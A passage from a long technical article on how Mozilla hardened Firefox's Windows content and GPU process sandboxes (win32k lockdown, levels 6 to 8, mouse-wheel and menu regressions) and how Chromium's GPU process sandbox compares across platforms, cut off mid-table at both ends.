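| Page drawing | Remoted | The GPU process draws the page |
| 2D canvas | Remoted | Firefox records drawing commands and replays them in the GPU process |
| WebGL | Remoted | Another process checks each command before passing it to the driver |
| Form controls | Reimplemented | Firefox draws them in its own style |
| Scrollbars | Reimplemented | Firefox draws them to match the system theme |
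| Line breaking in Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer | Remoted | Another process asks Windows, and Firefox stores the answers |
| Injected libraries | Worked around | Firefox blocks certain calls so that Windows uses a fallback |

Page drawing had been the most complicated case, because Firefox could use modern graphics hardware, an older Windows drawing system or software alone. Moving each method separately would have taken a lot of work, so Mozilla switched to WebRender, a drawing engine that runs in the GPU process, and had finished the switch by Firefox 92. WebRender has its own software mode for computers with unusable graphics drivers, so no machine needed the old methods.

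The canvas, which lets pages draw two-dimensional graphics, was easier to move to the GPU process but harder to keep fast. Pages call the function getImageData to read back the pixels they have drawn. After the move, Firefox had to fetch those pixels from the GPU process, which slowed down sites that called the function repeatedly. For pages that make the call at the start of a frame, Mozilla reduced the delay by detecting the pattern and preparing the data in advance. Other slowed applications still needed work when the restriction shipped. Mozilla had no good count of how many sites became faster or slower, because it relied on reports from sites and, according to its developers, those that became faster rarely wrote in.

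Mozilla also had to move WebGL's security checks on a page's 3D commands out of the content process, where an attacker who controlled the process could skip the checks.

Scrollbars, unlike unstyled form controls, appear on most pages, and users see the main scrollbar as part of the browser. If Firefox drew only that one in the Windows style, scrollbars inside the page would look different, so Firefox draws them all to match the system.

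When developers ran Firefox's full test suite with win32k disabled, they found a dependency they had missed. Firefox crashed when breaking lines in languages such as Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer. These languages are difficult for its own line-breaking code, so it uses Windows functions that depend on win32k. A new text library would eventually remove the need for those functions, but waiting for it might have delayed the restriction, so Mozilla sent the requests to another process instead. This was slow at first, but caching the results made the speed acceptable and sometimes better than before.

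Libraries that other companies inject into Firefox caused a less visible fault. Firefox avoids loading user32, a Windows library that uses win32k, but the injected libraries sometimes load it anyway. COM, the system through which Windows programs use each other's components, then makes win32k calls when it starts. The calls fail without an error message, which disables features that depend on COM, including Firefox's support for screen readers and other accessibility tools. Mozilla's workaround blocked the calls and forced COM to start without them, but at first it worked only on the 2017 Windows 10 Fall Creators Update and later.

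Mozilla tested the restriction in Nightly experiments before making it Nightly's default in Firefox 99. It backed out its first attempt to change the default after automated tests failed. One of the fixes was to update the test for enrolling users in the experiment, because the restriction would now be on for everyone. The restriction then shipped in Firefox 100.

Mozilla measured about a 15% gain when opening new tabs, because the content process no longer loaded the graphics libraries. Mozilla's *Enable win32k lockdown by default in Nightly* reports that three tests of content-process startup improved by 11 to 15% on 64-bit Windows 10, with one score falling from 69.46 to 58.83 (lower is better). An engineer confirmed that the restriction had caused the improvement. These tests measured startup speed, so the gains do not offset the slower canvas on an affected site.

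Firefox 100 did not apply the restriction to Windows 8 or to Windows 10 machines without the 2017 update. Mozilla was testing a fix for the injected libraries on those systems and promised support in a later release. That promise no longer matters for Windows 8 in current versions, because by Firefox 132 they ran only on Windows 10 and later. It is less clear whether Mozilla ever extended the restriction to old copies of Windows 10. Mozilla's source code in 2026 still includes the status "Operating system not supported", but it also uses that status for macOS and Linux, so its presence doesn't settle the question.

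Firefox also leaves win32k available if page drawing, WebGL, form controls or any media decoder still runs in the old way, or if the machine has incompatible Windows security settings. It adds the reason to crash reports, so developers can compare crashes on machines with and without the restriction. In Firefox 138 Mozilla extended the restriction to the plug-in process for OpenH264, a video codec. Mozilla first had to make the sandbox rules for different media plug-ins more distinct.

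### Levels 6, 7 and 8

Windows users can now select only these three levels. The settings below come from Mozilla's wiki, and the two rows on access follow from them.

| | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | USER_LIMITED | USER_LIMITED | USER_RESTRICTED |
| Integrity during startup | Low | Low | Low |
| Integrity after startup | Low | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Job object | JOB_LOCKDOWN | JOB_LOCKDOWN | JOB_LOCKDOWN |
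| Separate desktop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading a file open to all users of the computer | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Writing to a low-integrity file open to all users | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Mozilla raised the sandbox level to 6 to fix two related security flaws. In May 2020, Red Hat's *CVE-2020-12388 Mozilla* (2020) described one in which Firefox did not restrict content processes enough on Windows, so an attacker could escape the sandbox. Mozilla also added the change to the Extended Support Release, a slower-moving version that many organisations use and on which the Tor Project builds its browser. Tor Project's *Audit the Content Process Sandbox Level bump in ESR68.8 on Windows* called for a check that Mozilla had copied the change to the older code correctly and completely. The minimum level is now 6, so users cannot undo the fix by lowering the preference.

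Level 7 lowers the content process's integrity level from low to untrusted, the lowest in Windows. The process can then no longer write to the few places open to low-integrity programs, including the LocalLow folder. It still starts at low integrity and drops to untrusted once it has initialised. Mozilla had long wanted this change, and the user who requested it pointed out that Chrome already worked that way. It shipped in Firefox 128, under Mozilla's *Ship untrusted integrity on content process and extension process for Windows*. The lower integrity level made Firefox fall back to another method in certain tests of WebCodecs, which gives pages direct access to audio and video codecs, and those tests passed as a result.

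Level 8 keeps untrusted integrity but changes the token from USER_LIMITED to USER_RESTRICTED. USER_LIMITED still lets the content process use permissions granted to groups such as Users, which cover many files outside the home folder. The only general entry on USER_RESTRICTED's second list is a special identifier named RESTRICTED, and few files grant it access. The content process therefore can't read most of the file system or the registry (the Windows settings database).

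Owen was already trying to make Firefox run with this token in November 2017, but the sandbox itself was stopping the sandbox logs that would have helped from working properly. Level 8 reached Nightly in June 2024. In *Windows content process sandbox strengthening*, Owen (2024) asked testers who suspected that level 8 was causing a fault to go back to level 7 and try again. Mozilla soon backed the change out because of slower performance and problems with Encrypted Media Extensions, the system that sites use to play copy-protected video. Level 8 returned to Nightly that August.

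Mozilla next planned an experiment on Release users of Firefox 132, with level 8 for one group and the existing level for a control group. Testers found that the experiment's rules excluded anyone who had changed the sandbox preference, which the experiment itself changed for the level 8 group. Firefox therefore removed those users from the experiment after a restart, while the control group stayed in. Mozilla's *[Experiment] Users will be unenrolled from the “userrestricted” branch of the experiment* records that Mozilla corrected the rules and retested them before full testing. Without the correction, the experiment would have lost level 8 users who restarted the browser because something had broken.

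In December 2024 Owen added an exemption for machines with the library ks3rdhmpg.dll. Firefox crashed on them at level 8, apparently because the token blocked access to a Windows directory of shared system libraries. If the parent process has loaded ks3rdhmpg.dll, the content process can still use permissions granted to the Everyone group. This also opens other resources, but only those that also grant access to RESTRICTED, so Owen (2024), in *When ks3rdhmpg.dll is loaded in the parent, allow Everyone SID for USER_RESTRICTED*, judged it still better than USER_LIMITED. In 2017 Mozilla had dealt with such libraries by blocking them or by holding back the restriction for all users, but this time it weakened the restriction only on the affected machines.

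The wiki still labels level 7 "Release" and level 8 "Nightly", which was accurate for a few months in 2024 but is now out of date. Mozilla's *Firefox Security and Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025) explains that the new token rolled out in Firefox 134 and became the default in Firefox 135, which came out on 4 February 2025. This matches a report in *Sandbox how many levels are there?*, where a user found the preference at 8 in version 136.0.4 without having changed it. The settings code in Firefox 148 also handles level 8 without limiting it to Nightly.

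The new token for level 8 works only if WebGL, all media decoders and the networking for video calls run outside the content process. If any of them does not, Firefox applies level 7, even when the preference is set to 8. Level 8 therefore depends on some of the same rewriting as the win32k restriction, which helps explain why Owen took more than seven years to get it from first attempts to the default.

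The user on version 136.0.4 had checked the setting because that version fixed a sandbox escape. According to Mozilla (2025), a compromised child process could get the parent process to return a handle with more power than intended. Attackers had already used a similar flaw in Chrome. A stricter token for the content process offers little protection if the parent process grants access that the token would have denied. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025) reported that contestants attacked Firefox twice at the Pwn2Own hacking competition later in 2025, and that neither attack escaped the sandbox. Two attempts are too few to measure how much level 8 added.

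## Firefox's GPU process sandbox, 2017 to 2023

Mozilla could restrict content processes more tightly partly because it had moved drawing into the GPU process. This move made the GPU process more valuable to an attacker, but stable Firefox on Windows ran it without a sandbox until February 2023. Mozilla's *Enable sandbox protections for the Windows GPU process* (bug 1347710) covers almost six years in which developers turned the sandbox on five times and withdrew it four times. A separate preference, `security.sandbox.gpu.level`, controls this sandbox, and 0 again means no sandbox.

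| When | Setting | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Nightly 55 | Level 1 | Virtual-reality headsets | Preference set to 0 |
| February 2019, Nightly 67 | Level 1 | Transparent menus, and the speed of one startup test | Backout |
| Spring 2020, Nightly | Level 1 with access to the shader cache | Mouse-wheel scrolling for some users | Backout |
| Later in 2020, Nightly | The same, but not on Intel GPUs | Scrolling again | Backout, and the work stalled |
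| October 2022, Nightly 108 | Level 1 | Shader cache, hardware acceleration and scrolling | Left on while developers worked on the faults |
| February 2023, Firefox 110 | Level 1 | Scrolling with a mouse utility | Left on, with a workaround in the release notes |
| Late 2023, Nightly 122 | Level 2 | Fonts | Backout |

### 2017: virtual-reality headsets

The Mozilla developer David Parks first tried almost the strictest settings in Chromium's sandbox library, and they seemed to work. Bob Owen, who reviewed the patch, noticed that it never called the function that tightens the sandbox after startup, so the GPU process had not run under those settings. With the call in place, Parks had to accept a less restrictive access token (USER_LIMITED) and a low integrity level instead of untrusted. Owen believed that Chromium's GPU process used the same two settings.

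Parks also found that a broken GPU process was easy to overlook. If the sandbox stopped it from using the graphics card, Firefox drew web pages in software instead, and they still looked fine. Only the troubleshooting page, about:support, showed the difference.

Mozilla decided to start lower, at level 1, which only removed administrator rights and reduced the process to low integrity. If Nightly ran well for about a week, developers would move it to level 2, which used Parks's stronger token.

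Level 1 of the sandbox landed for Firefox 55 and broke WebVR, which let web pages use virtual-reality headsets. The GPU process loaded the Oculus and SteamVR libraries, and a developer found that the sandbox seemed to stop the process from sending messages to SteamVR's programs. A list of exceptions might not have worked for long, because the headset makers could change their libraries at any time. One developer also lost Direct3D 11, the Windows interface for hardware graphics, apparently because of programming tools on the same machine. Usage data showed this was extremely rare, and the developer did not think it was worth worrying about.

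Mozilla planned to turn WebVR on for everyone in Firefox 55, so it had to disable the GPU process sandbox. According to Mozilla's *Disable the GPU process sandbox due to various issues*, developers kept the sandbox code but set its preference to 0, which let the VR team continue testing with the sandbox.

The lasting fix was to run the headset libraries in their own process. Mozilla's *[meta] Move VRService to its own process* first scheduled this for Firefox 56, then 58, and later 63 or 64. The change reached Nightly on Windows in version 66, according to Mozilla's *Enable VR process in Nightly, on Windows*. The new process also needed a sandbox. Firefox's sandbox rules were hard-coded, but users could update their headset software at any time, so Mozilla asked its makers to keep their files under predictable paths. A single wildcard rule would then still work after an update.

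### 2019: menus that did not appear

Chris Martin, who had taken over the work at Mozilla, turned level 1 of the sandbox back on for Nightly on 8 February 2019 (Martin, 2019, *Bug 1347710*). He kept the sandbox off for anyone who had disabled the VR process, because the headset code would then still run in the GPU process.

By the next day, Nightly users on Windows 7 and Windows 10 could not open the browser's main menu, and many other buttons did nothing. One user narrowed down the responsible changes, and Mozilla backed out the sandbox the same day. In Mozilla's *Firefox Nightly 67.0a1 (2019-02-09) GUI is broken*, a user commented that they had seen the fault long before, after setting the preference to 1 by hand, but had not reported it because an existing report seemed to cover it.

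Automated tests found a second problem in the test configuration that used WebRender, where the time Firefox took to restore the previous session rose by 133%, from 378.96 to 884.58. The backout brought it down again. In the ordinary 64-bit Windows 10 configuration, the backout improved the same test by only 5%, so the large slowdown was specific to WebRender, which most users did not yet have.

Martin took longer to work out why the menus weren't appearing. Firefox had correctly painted the menu and combined its layers into a final image, but the image never reached the screen. Martin suspected the stacking order of the windows, then a recent code change, before finding the cause.

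The menu is a partly transparent window owned by the main process, which runs at medium integrity. To show it, the GPU process called the Windows function UpdateLayeredWindow with a handle to that window. The sandboxed GPU process ran at low integrity, so the call failed with an "access denied" error. All the Firefox code that made this call ignored the error, so nothing crashed and no check failed.

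Martin tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop using the GPU process to combine the layers of transparent windows | The menu worked, but extensions' pop-up panels broke |
| Give the GPU process an independent window | The whole window became opaque |
| Make the UpdateLayeredWindow call in the main process | Windows rejected it, because processes cannot share a device context, the object that holds the drawing |
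| Cover the menu with a child window that the GPU process owned | Panels ignored clicks, and some address-bar suggestions did not appear |

Owen had suggested the child window, and Firefox already did something similar for another drawing method. Another Mozilla developer, Aaron Klotz, objected that Windows links the input queues of a parent and child window, so if one process stopped handling messages, the other would hang too. Martin separated the queues without trouble in a small test program, but the same change stopped keyboard and mouse input everywhere in Firefox.

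Martin then read Chromium's code and found a design that avoided the ownership problem. The main process keeps the window and shares a block of memory with the GPU process. The GPU process draws into that memory and reports that it has finished, and the main process copies the image to the screen. This is another case of remoting, but only the final copy moves to the main process.

Firefox's messaging system made even that awkward. In Martin's first version, the GPU process requested the memory from the main process and waited for a reply. Firefox doesn't allow the GPU process to wait on the main process, and working around that restriction would have required a new thread to keep the two from blocking each other. Martin instead had the main process set up the memory before requesting a drawing. By early 2020 the menus worked with the sandbox on.

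### 2020: the shader cache and the mouse wheel

Before the next attempt, Martin fixed a slowdown. The sandbox had blocked access to shader-cache, the folder in the user's profile where Firefox saves compiled shaders, which caused what Martin called a "HUGE" loss of performance. Mozilla exempted that folder. A blocked cache may well explain the 133% slowdown of the year before, since WebRender depends heavily on compiled shaders, but Mozilla did not say so.

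The message accompanying the new change in Mozilla's *Bug 1347710* ended with "Hopefully there are no further complications and this can stay landed." Some Nightly users then found that the mouse wheel no longer scrolled pages. Their reports suggested that the problem affected laptops with Intel GPUs, and Mozilla backed the change out.

Martin next enabled the sandbox on Nightly only for machines with non-Intel GPUs, to keep new code from breaking it there while developers investigated the Intel machines. This was a reasonable precaution, but it was based on a pattern in the reports rather than a known cause, and scrolling failed again. Intel graphics are so common in business laptops that they would appear in most lists of faulty laptops whether or not they caused the fault.

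This time Mozilla left the fault in Nightly for a while because its developers needed information from affected users. They had been "completely unable to reproduce the issue", even with similar hardware and drivers. Mozilla's *Help request from Firefox developers* asked anyone with Windows 10, Nightly and a wheel mouse to set the preference to 1 and try to scroll. Data from three users did not reveal the cause. Martin asked for another backout, and the work stalled for more than two years.

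### 2022: back in Nightly

To prepare for the sandbox's return, Martin worked on making its status easier to check. Mozilla added the sandbox level to about:support and to crash reports, so that developers could tell whether a crashed browser had been running with the sandbox. Firefox sends crash reports only if users agree. When requesting permission to collect the data, Martin acknowledged that existing measurements could already show whether the sandbox had been running, though less directly.

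On 26 October, Martin (2022, *Bug 1347710*) changed how Firefox stores the preference, and the sandbox was on in Nightly 108 a day later. Almost immediately, a user reported that WebRender had fallen back to software and that setting the sandbox level to 0 restored hardware acceleration. The shader cache had also stopped working again, despite the exemption added in 2020. The evidence was one line in the about:support log, and Martin fixed the fault within version 108 (Mozilla, *Shader disk cache is not supported with nightly on Windows*).

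Neither fault crashed the browser, so neither could have shown up in the new crash data. The same was true of the mouse wheel fault, which returned for some users within days. This time Mozilla left the sandbox on in Nightly while it investigated.

### The cause of the scrolling failure

The first reporter in Mozilla's *Mousewheel scrolling broken when GPU sandbox is enabled* had a company laptop with an Intel GPU, which fitted the old pattern. Scrolling failed under the reporter's normal Windows account but worked under an administrator account or with software rendering. Martin suspected Windows permissions and asked about Symantec's security software. The reporter had it installed, but stopping its services did not help, and another affected user did not have it. The reporter would not publicly post the laptop's full diagnostics or name the employer.

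Another user asked whether anyone ran X-Mouse Button Control, a utility that reassigns mouse buttons. Two people in the discussion did, and changing one of its options restored scrolling. Martin installed it and could finally reproduce the fault.

The GPU process owns a child window that covers the page area, because one Windows drawing interface requires the window to belong to the process that draws in it. Firefox disables this window so that Windows sends mouse input to the main process's window instead. X-Mouse Button Control intercepts wheel messages and does its own check for which window is under the pointer. That check returned the GPU process's window even though it was disabled.

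Without a sandbox the mistake did no harm, because the window passed the message up to its parent in the main process. With the sandbox on, the window belonged to a low-integrity process, and Windows does not let such a process post messages to a medium-integrity window, so the scroll message was lost. As with the menus, the restriction stopped the GPU process from acting on a window it did not own, but this fault also depended on third-party software.

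Scrolling worked if the GPU process started at medium integrity and dropped to low afterwards. Martin was reluctant to do that, because a compromised GPU process could then flood the main process with false input. Chrome had a similar window without the fault, so Martin compared the two in detail and found no difference that mattered. The utility's author then explained that the utility had special rules for Chrome and Edge, which Firefox had never needed before.

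Mozilla closed the report as fixed in Firefox 109, although scrolling still failed. The change only added a note to about:support when the GPU process's window received input it should never get. A user later filed a duplicate with Mozilla, *Mousewheel scrolling not working on Windows*, and called the word "fixed" misleading because they had thought the fault was a new one.

The 2020 failure remains unexplained. Martin asked someone who had reported it, a member of a company's IT department, who said they had never used X-Mouse Button Control. The fault disappeared when they changed laptops. Martin concluded that other programs probably redirect wheel messages in the same way, and that the problem would grow once the sandbox reached more users.

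### Firefox 110

The sandbox reached Beta with Firefox 109 and the stable release with Firefox 110, in February 2023. In Mozilla's *Enable the GPU sandbox in Release*, Martin wrote that Beta had been "pretty quiet", but by then users had filed at least five duplicates of the scrolling report, one of them on Beta 109.

Mozilla also released the sandbox in a weaker form than it wanted. gHacks' *Firefox 110 will launch with GPU Sandboxing on Windows* attributed this to an unfinished fix for file system access. Martin thought that a weak sandbox was still better than none, and that the fix would probably follow in a version or two.

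Mozilla knew that the release would stop some people's mouse wheels from working. Mozilla's *X-Mouse Button Control in Firefox 110* warned users about the conflict and explained that Mozilla did not know when the utility's author would have a fix ready, and that the sandbox benefited all Firefox users. The release notes described which option to change. People who upgraded still reported that scrolling had stopped, and developers marked at least nine more reports as duplicates. Such counts are a poor measure of how many people had the fault, because most users never file a report. Version 2.20 of X-Mouse Button Control later resolved the conflict.

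Mozilla withdrew the sandbox for everyone in 2019 and 2020 because of faults like this. By 2023 it knew the cause and had a workaround that took a user a minute, so it could leave the restriction in place.

### How much more testing would have helped

Martin asked for no special testing before Firefox 110, expecting faults that depended on individual users' machines, and "wouldn't even know what to ask of QA". That was a fair judgement for the mouse-wheel fault. Mozilla had failed to reproduce it with similar hardware and drivers, and nobody had reason to install one particular mouse utility until a user named it, by which point a test could only have confirmed what developers knew.

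The argument is much weaker for the earlier failures. Mozilla's own VR developers had the headsets that stopped working in 2017. Anyone who opened the main menu on an affected build in 2019 would have seen the fault. Mozilla could also have found the slower session restore by running its existing test before the change landed. Many automated tests would still have missed the menu fault, because the image in memory was correct. To catch it, a test would have had to check what appeared on the screen, or Firefox would have had to report the error it ignored.

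Mozilla could also have caught the second loss of the shader cache. It had known since 2020 that the GPU process needed the folder, and a test could have started Firefox with the sandbox on and checked that the cache worked. The fallback to software drawing would have been harder to catch. A test machine with a real graphics card could have checked for it, but a similar fault in 2017 had depended on what else a developer had installed.

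### Level 2 and the fonts

In late 2023 Martin tried to tighten the sandbox further and went through its settings one at a time. Mozilla's *Tighten GPU Sandbox Further* lists what happened:

| Setting | Stricter value tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job object | JOB_RESTRICTED | The GPU process lost access to the window it draws in |
| Integrity level | Untrusted | Shared memory for virtual reality failed to start |
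| Token during startup | USER_NON_ADMIN | The GPU process lost access to the window |
| Token after startup | USER_LIMITED | Worked in Martin's tests |

Only the last change survived, the token Parks had settled on for level 2 in 2017. Martin held it back until the start of a Nightly cycle to give it as much testing time as possible. It landed for Firefox 122, but Mozilla soon linked at least six regressions to it and backed it out. The most persistent regressions involved fonts. Developers reproduced some of these, but not the one they thought was probably the worst. They paused the work to discuss whether a stricter GPU sandbox was worth the trouble, although this token would have matched Chrome's.

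Mozilla tried the USER_LIMITED token again in 2025 and reverted it at least once on Nightly. By Firefox 146, Nightly was using the token, and font crashes had come from only two installations. Mozilla's *Use USER_LIMITED for the Windows GPU process sandbox on early Beta* extended it to the first part of the Beta cycle to see whether the crashes were more common among a larger group of users.

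## Chromium's GPU process

Chrome's GPU process on Windows already had the USER_LIMITED token in February 2020, but Chromium's developers have not managed to tighten it further. They also prepared a different kind of Windows sandbox for the process but later dropped it. Since at least early 2024, they have been rebuilding part of the graphics code so it can move into the renderer, which has a much stricter sandbox.

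### Why the sandbox is looser than the renderer's

The GPU process loads graphics drivers, which come from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other chip makers. A driver reads its own libraries and settings, opens devices and makes system calls, all of which differ between machines. The renderer does not need this access because it sends its drawing commands to the GPU process. Those commands still come from web pages, so a malicious site may be able to reach a bug in the GPU process.

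Two changes for ChromeOS, Google's Linux-based operating system, show how specific the rules have to be. Chromium's *Add libvulkan read permissios to AMD GPU sandbox* let the GPU process read AMD's driver libraries for Vulkan, a graphics interface. Without that access, WebGPU, a newer way for web pages to use the graphics card, would not have worked on AMD Chromebooks. Chromium's *linux sandbox* changed the filter for ARM machines to allow one more system call, fstatfs. A security patch to the C library had made its loader use that call, and in local tests one type of Chromebook could no longer reach the login screen.

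Other faults are harder to see, because Chromium, like Firefox, falls back to drawing in software if the GPU process fails to start or crashes too often. Chromium's August 2025 source code distinguishes these two causes in its logs and gradually discounts old crashes, so that occasional ones do not add up and disable the GPU.

### Restrictions on each platform

Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, classifies the GPU process on each operating system. The source code from the second half of 2025 gives more detail:

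| Platform | Classification for version 128 | Restrictions in the 2025 source code |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Sandboxed | Limited token, low integrity and a ban on starting other programs |
| macOS | Sandboxed | Seatbelt rules |
| ChromeOS | Sandboxed | System call filter, with rules for each GPU maker |
| Other Linux | Unsandboxed | The same filter code as ChromeOS |
| Android | Unsandboxed | Only Android's own limits on apps, unless an experimental flag is on |

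The Windows diagnostics that Chromium published in February 2020 allow a direct comparison between the GPU process and the renderer. Each digit in the last row represents a group of Windows security settings called mitigations.

| | GPU process | Renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Limited | Lockdown |
| Integrity level | Low | Untrusted |
| Mitigations | 01111001010110000000000000010000 | 01111001110110000000000000010000 |

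The two strings differ only in the ninth digit, which represents the win32k block. The GPU process had nine of the renderer's ten mitigations, including one that stops a process from loading libraries Microsoft has not signed. The GPU process was therefore looser in three respects: its token, its integrity level and its access to win32k, which it needs to put images on the screen.

According to a comment in the August 2025 code, the token has stayed the same because the next stricter one, USER_RESTRICTED, breaks DirectX and OpenGL, the interfaces through which Chromium uses the graphics card. Mozilla got Firefox's content process to run with USER_RESTRICTED only after moving the graphics drivers out of that process.

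The GPU process also shares the user's desktop and can use windows that belong to other processes. Stricter job-object settings would break that access, as Martin later found in Firefox. Chromium's developers considered giving the GPU process its own stand-in window, but that could cause a deadlock in which a renderer waited for the GPU process while the GPU process waited for the browser's main thread. They left window messages out of the GPU process and use the job object only to stop it from starting other programs.

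Chromium relaxes one restriction on machines that need it. Before starting the GPU process, the browser checks whether a low-integrity process could use the current desktop. If it could not, as on the desktop that Windows uses for its login screen, Chromium starts the GPU process at normal integrity and lowers its integrity level after it has loaded the Windows library that needs the desktop. Martin was reluctant to use this delay in Firefox, but Chromium applies it only where the check fails, so most users keep the stricter startup.

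On Windows, Chromium also has a second, unsandboxed GPU process that runs DirectX diagnostics and collects information about DirectX 12 and Vulkan. Because a separate process does this work, the one that draws web pages does not need the extra rights. *No DX Diag and DX12/Vulkan Info collection* (Chen, 2019) stopped Chromium from starting the unsandboxed process for users who had turned the GPU off.

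On Linux, the code does not seem to match the classification. In the November 2025 source, Chromium uses one function for both ChromeOS and desktop Linux. The function selects rules for AMD, Intel or Nvidia hardware, or for virtual machines' graphics devices, and then applies the system call filter. On a laptop with both Intel and Nvidia graphics, the GPU process gets the exemptions for both.

The likely explanation is that the filter is not guaranteed to start on desktop Linux. Chromium can install it only while the GPU process has a single thread. Chromium pauses its own background threads first, but a driver may have started others. A command-line switch makes sandbox failures fatal, which implies that the process can otherwise run without the filter. Google chooses the hardware and drivers for ChromeOS, so it can ensure that the filter starts there.

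Even with the filter, the GPU process has less protection than a renderer because it starts as a copy of an unsandboxed template process and so lacks the renderer's namespaces. Many Linux machines probably have some filtering, so "unsandboxed" in the version 128 list is best read as a warning about the worst case.

Chromium rates each security bug by the least-sandboxed platform on which it occurs, so a flaw in the GPU process can be rated as an unsandboxed bug even though Windows and macOS users have some protection.

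On macOS, the GPU process is already inside its Seatbelt sandbox when the graphics code starts, and that code only checks that the sandbox is active. In 2024 Chromium's developers were looking for a way to collect data on sandbox violations from users' Macs. According to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*, such data would let them be "a lot more ambitious" in tightening the macOS rules.

### The experimental Android sandbox

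Chrome's GPU process on Android has no additional Chromium sandbox by default, though Android filters the system calls of every app. Chromium's developers wanted to build a stricter sandbox with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process permanently restrict its own access to files, but Android's filter did not allow the three system calls that Landlock needs.

*Allow Landlock Syscalls*, a change to Android's C library that OmniROM copied, added the Landlock calls to Android's list of allowed system calls so that Chrome's GPU process could run "under a stronger sandbox". Its developers considered the risk low because a program can use these calls only to restrict its own access. They tested the calls in a modified copy of Chrome.

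Landlock arrived in Linux kernel 5.13, and many phones have older kernels, so Chrome has to check whether Landlock is available before using it. In Chromium's November 2025 source code, the Landlock sandbox was still experimental and off by default.

Android's developers have meanwhile restricted all apps' access to the GPU's kernel driver. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes the work on phones with Arm's Mali GPUs. Apps send commands to the driver through ioctl calls. Google wanted to block old and debugging commands without affecting ordinary drawing commands. It also reserved performance-measurement commands for developers' tools and apps marked as debuggable.

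Google first applied the rule for measurement commands to selected system apps, in a mode that logged violations without blocking them. Once the logs showed no breakage, it applied the rule to all apps and let developers opt out by marking an app as debuggable, using a rooted device or requesting a permanent exemption. Google could sort one driver's commands by purpose and watch real apps use them before blocking anything. That made the task easier than designing Chromium's Linux filter, which has to accommodate drivers whose needs its developers don't fully know.

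### The abandoned AppContainer

Chromium's developers prepared to put the GPU process in an AppContainer on Windows. *Add AppContainer support to Service Manager* (Forshaw, 2018) added the groundwork in February. The code initially supported only the GPU sandbox and was to be turned on in a later change.

Almost seven years later, running Chromium's GPU process in an AppContainer was still an experiment. Version 132 had two flags for it. The first enabled the AppContainer and was off by default. The second selected LPAC, the stricter variant, and was on by default but had no effect without the first. Anyone who turned on the first flag therefore got LPAC unless they also turned off the second.

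Both flags were gone by version 139, as Debian's *features.cc* shows, and the GPU process code from August 2025 no longer contains AppContainer support. Neither file includes a reason for the removal. The November 2025 source still has AppContainer flags for the renderer, the printing service and the network service, so Chromium had not abandoned AppContainers in general.

Graphics drivers are the most likely obstacle. An LPAC denies access to many of the same files as USER_RESTRICTED, so a driver that looks for a file or setting in an unexpected place would fail in either sandbox. But this is an inference from a comment about a different restriction, and the developers may instead have removed the experiment because nobody was working on it.

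Chromium did not replace the AppContainer with another Windows restriction of similar strength. In August 2025 the GPU process had the same token and, after startup, the same integrity level as in 2020.

### Removing a software renderer

Developers can also make a loosely sandboxed process safer by removing code from it. SwiftShader draws graphics on the CPU when no usable GPU is available. It compiles a page's shaders into machine code as it runs, which Chromium's developers did not want happening in what they called the "weakly sandboxed GPU process". An attacker could force Chrome to use SwiftShader even on a computer with a working GPU, because the browser switched to it after running out of graphics memory three times.

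Some organisations depended on the software fallback. In the discussion Lang (2026) took part in, a developer at the mapping company Esri said that many public-sector customers used virtual machines without GPUs, often for security reasons. Another participant listed more than 20 US government and military bodies that needed the fallback. A third worked for a company with tens of thousands of users on SwiftShader.

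In March 2025 the Chromium developer David Adrian replaced the plan for outright removal with separate steps for each platform. On Windows, Chromium would switch to WARP, Microsoft's software renderer, when it disabled SwiftShader. On macOS and Linux, it would try disabling SwiftShader without a replacement. By July, Chromium had added an enterprise policy that let administrators turn SwiftShader back on.

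The change began reaching some users with Chrome 139 and reached everyone on version 141 or later around 19 November 2025. Even then, a tester found SwiftShader active when a new installation first ran, but not after a restart. Lang explained that Chrome has to choose a renderer so early in startup that a new profile may not yet have Google's remote settings. Because the restriction depended on a remote flag, some new installations ran without it for one session.

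WARP still carries some of the risk, because it also generates machine code in the GPU process. Lang considered it safer because Direct3D 11, the interface to WARP, checks commands more thoroughly, and because a page can no longer force the switch by causing crashes. Linux users without a GPU lost WebGL by default. Lang wanted to support the software renderers that many Linux systems already include, but Chromium had not tested them enough to judge their safety.

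SwiftShader caused another fault in 2026. Chromium used to load SwiftShader's library before applying the GPU sandbox, because once the sandbox is on, Windows accepts only libraries signed by Microsoft. Chromium 148 stopped loading the library early unless a command-line option called for it. WebGPU still tried to use SwiftShader when it found no suitable graphics card, and Windows now blocked the library from loading.

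In an ordinary installation, the page got no software fallback. The result was much worse for apps built with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs out of Chromium, if they were packaged in Microsoft's AppX or MSIX format. Windows treated the unsigned library as tampering, ended the GPU process and marked the app as needing repair. In *fix*, codebytere (2026) reproduced the crash with a single WebGPU request and restored the early loading.

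The fault appeared because developers removed an old preparation step without finding everything that relied on it. The library signature rule had not changed. A test in an unpackaged browser could easily have missed the fault, because the GPU process kept running there.

### Moving ANGLE into the renderer

The largest current project concerns ANGLE, the library that translates WebGL commands into commands for the machine's own graphics interface, such as Direct3D. ANGLE runs in the GPU process because its output goes to the driver. It is complex C++ code that handles shaders and other data from web pages, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it gets the GPU process's wider access.

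Chromium's developers are changing ANGLE to produce commands for Dawn, Chromium's implementation of WebGPU. Dawn has a client-server design for programs whose sandbox denies them access to the driver. The client runs inside the sandbox and passes commands to a server outside it. This changes what happens when a page draws a triangle with WebGL:

| Step | Current design | Planned design |
|---|---|---|
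| 1 | The renderer sends the WebGL commands to the GPU process | ANGLE translates the WebGL commands inside the renderer |
| 2 | ANGLE translates them in the GPU process | Dawn's client sends the translated commands to the GPU process |
| 3 | ANGLE calls the graphics driver | Dawn's server checks them and calls the graphics driver |

An attacker who exploited ANGLE in the planned design would still be inside the renderer's sandbox. Mozilla instead moved WebGL out of Firefox's content process. Both designs keep the driver out of the process that runs the page's code, but Chromium's would also keep the translator inside the stricter sandbox.

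Chromium's quarterly reports show slow but steady progress until late 2025:

| Period | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | Relatively early, with no estimated completion date |
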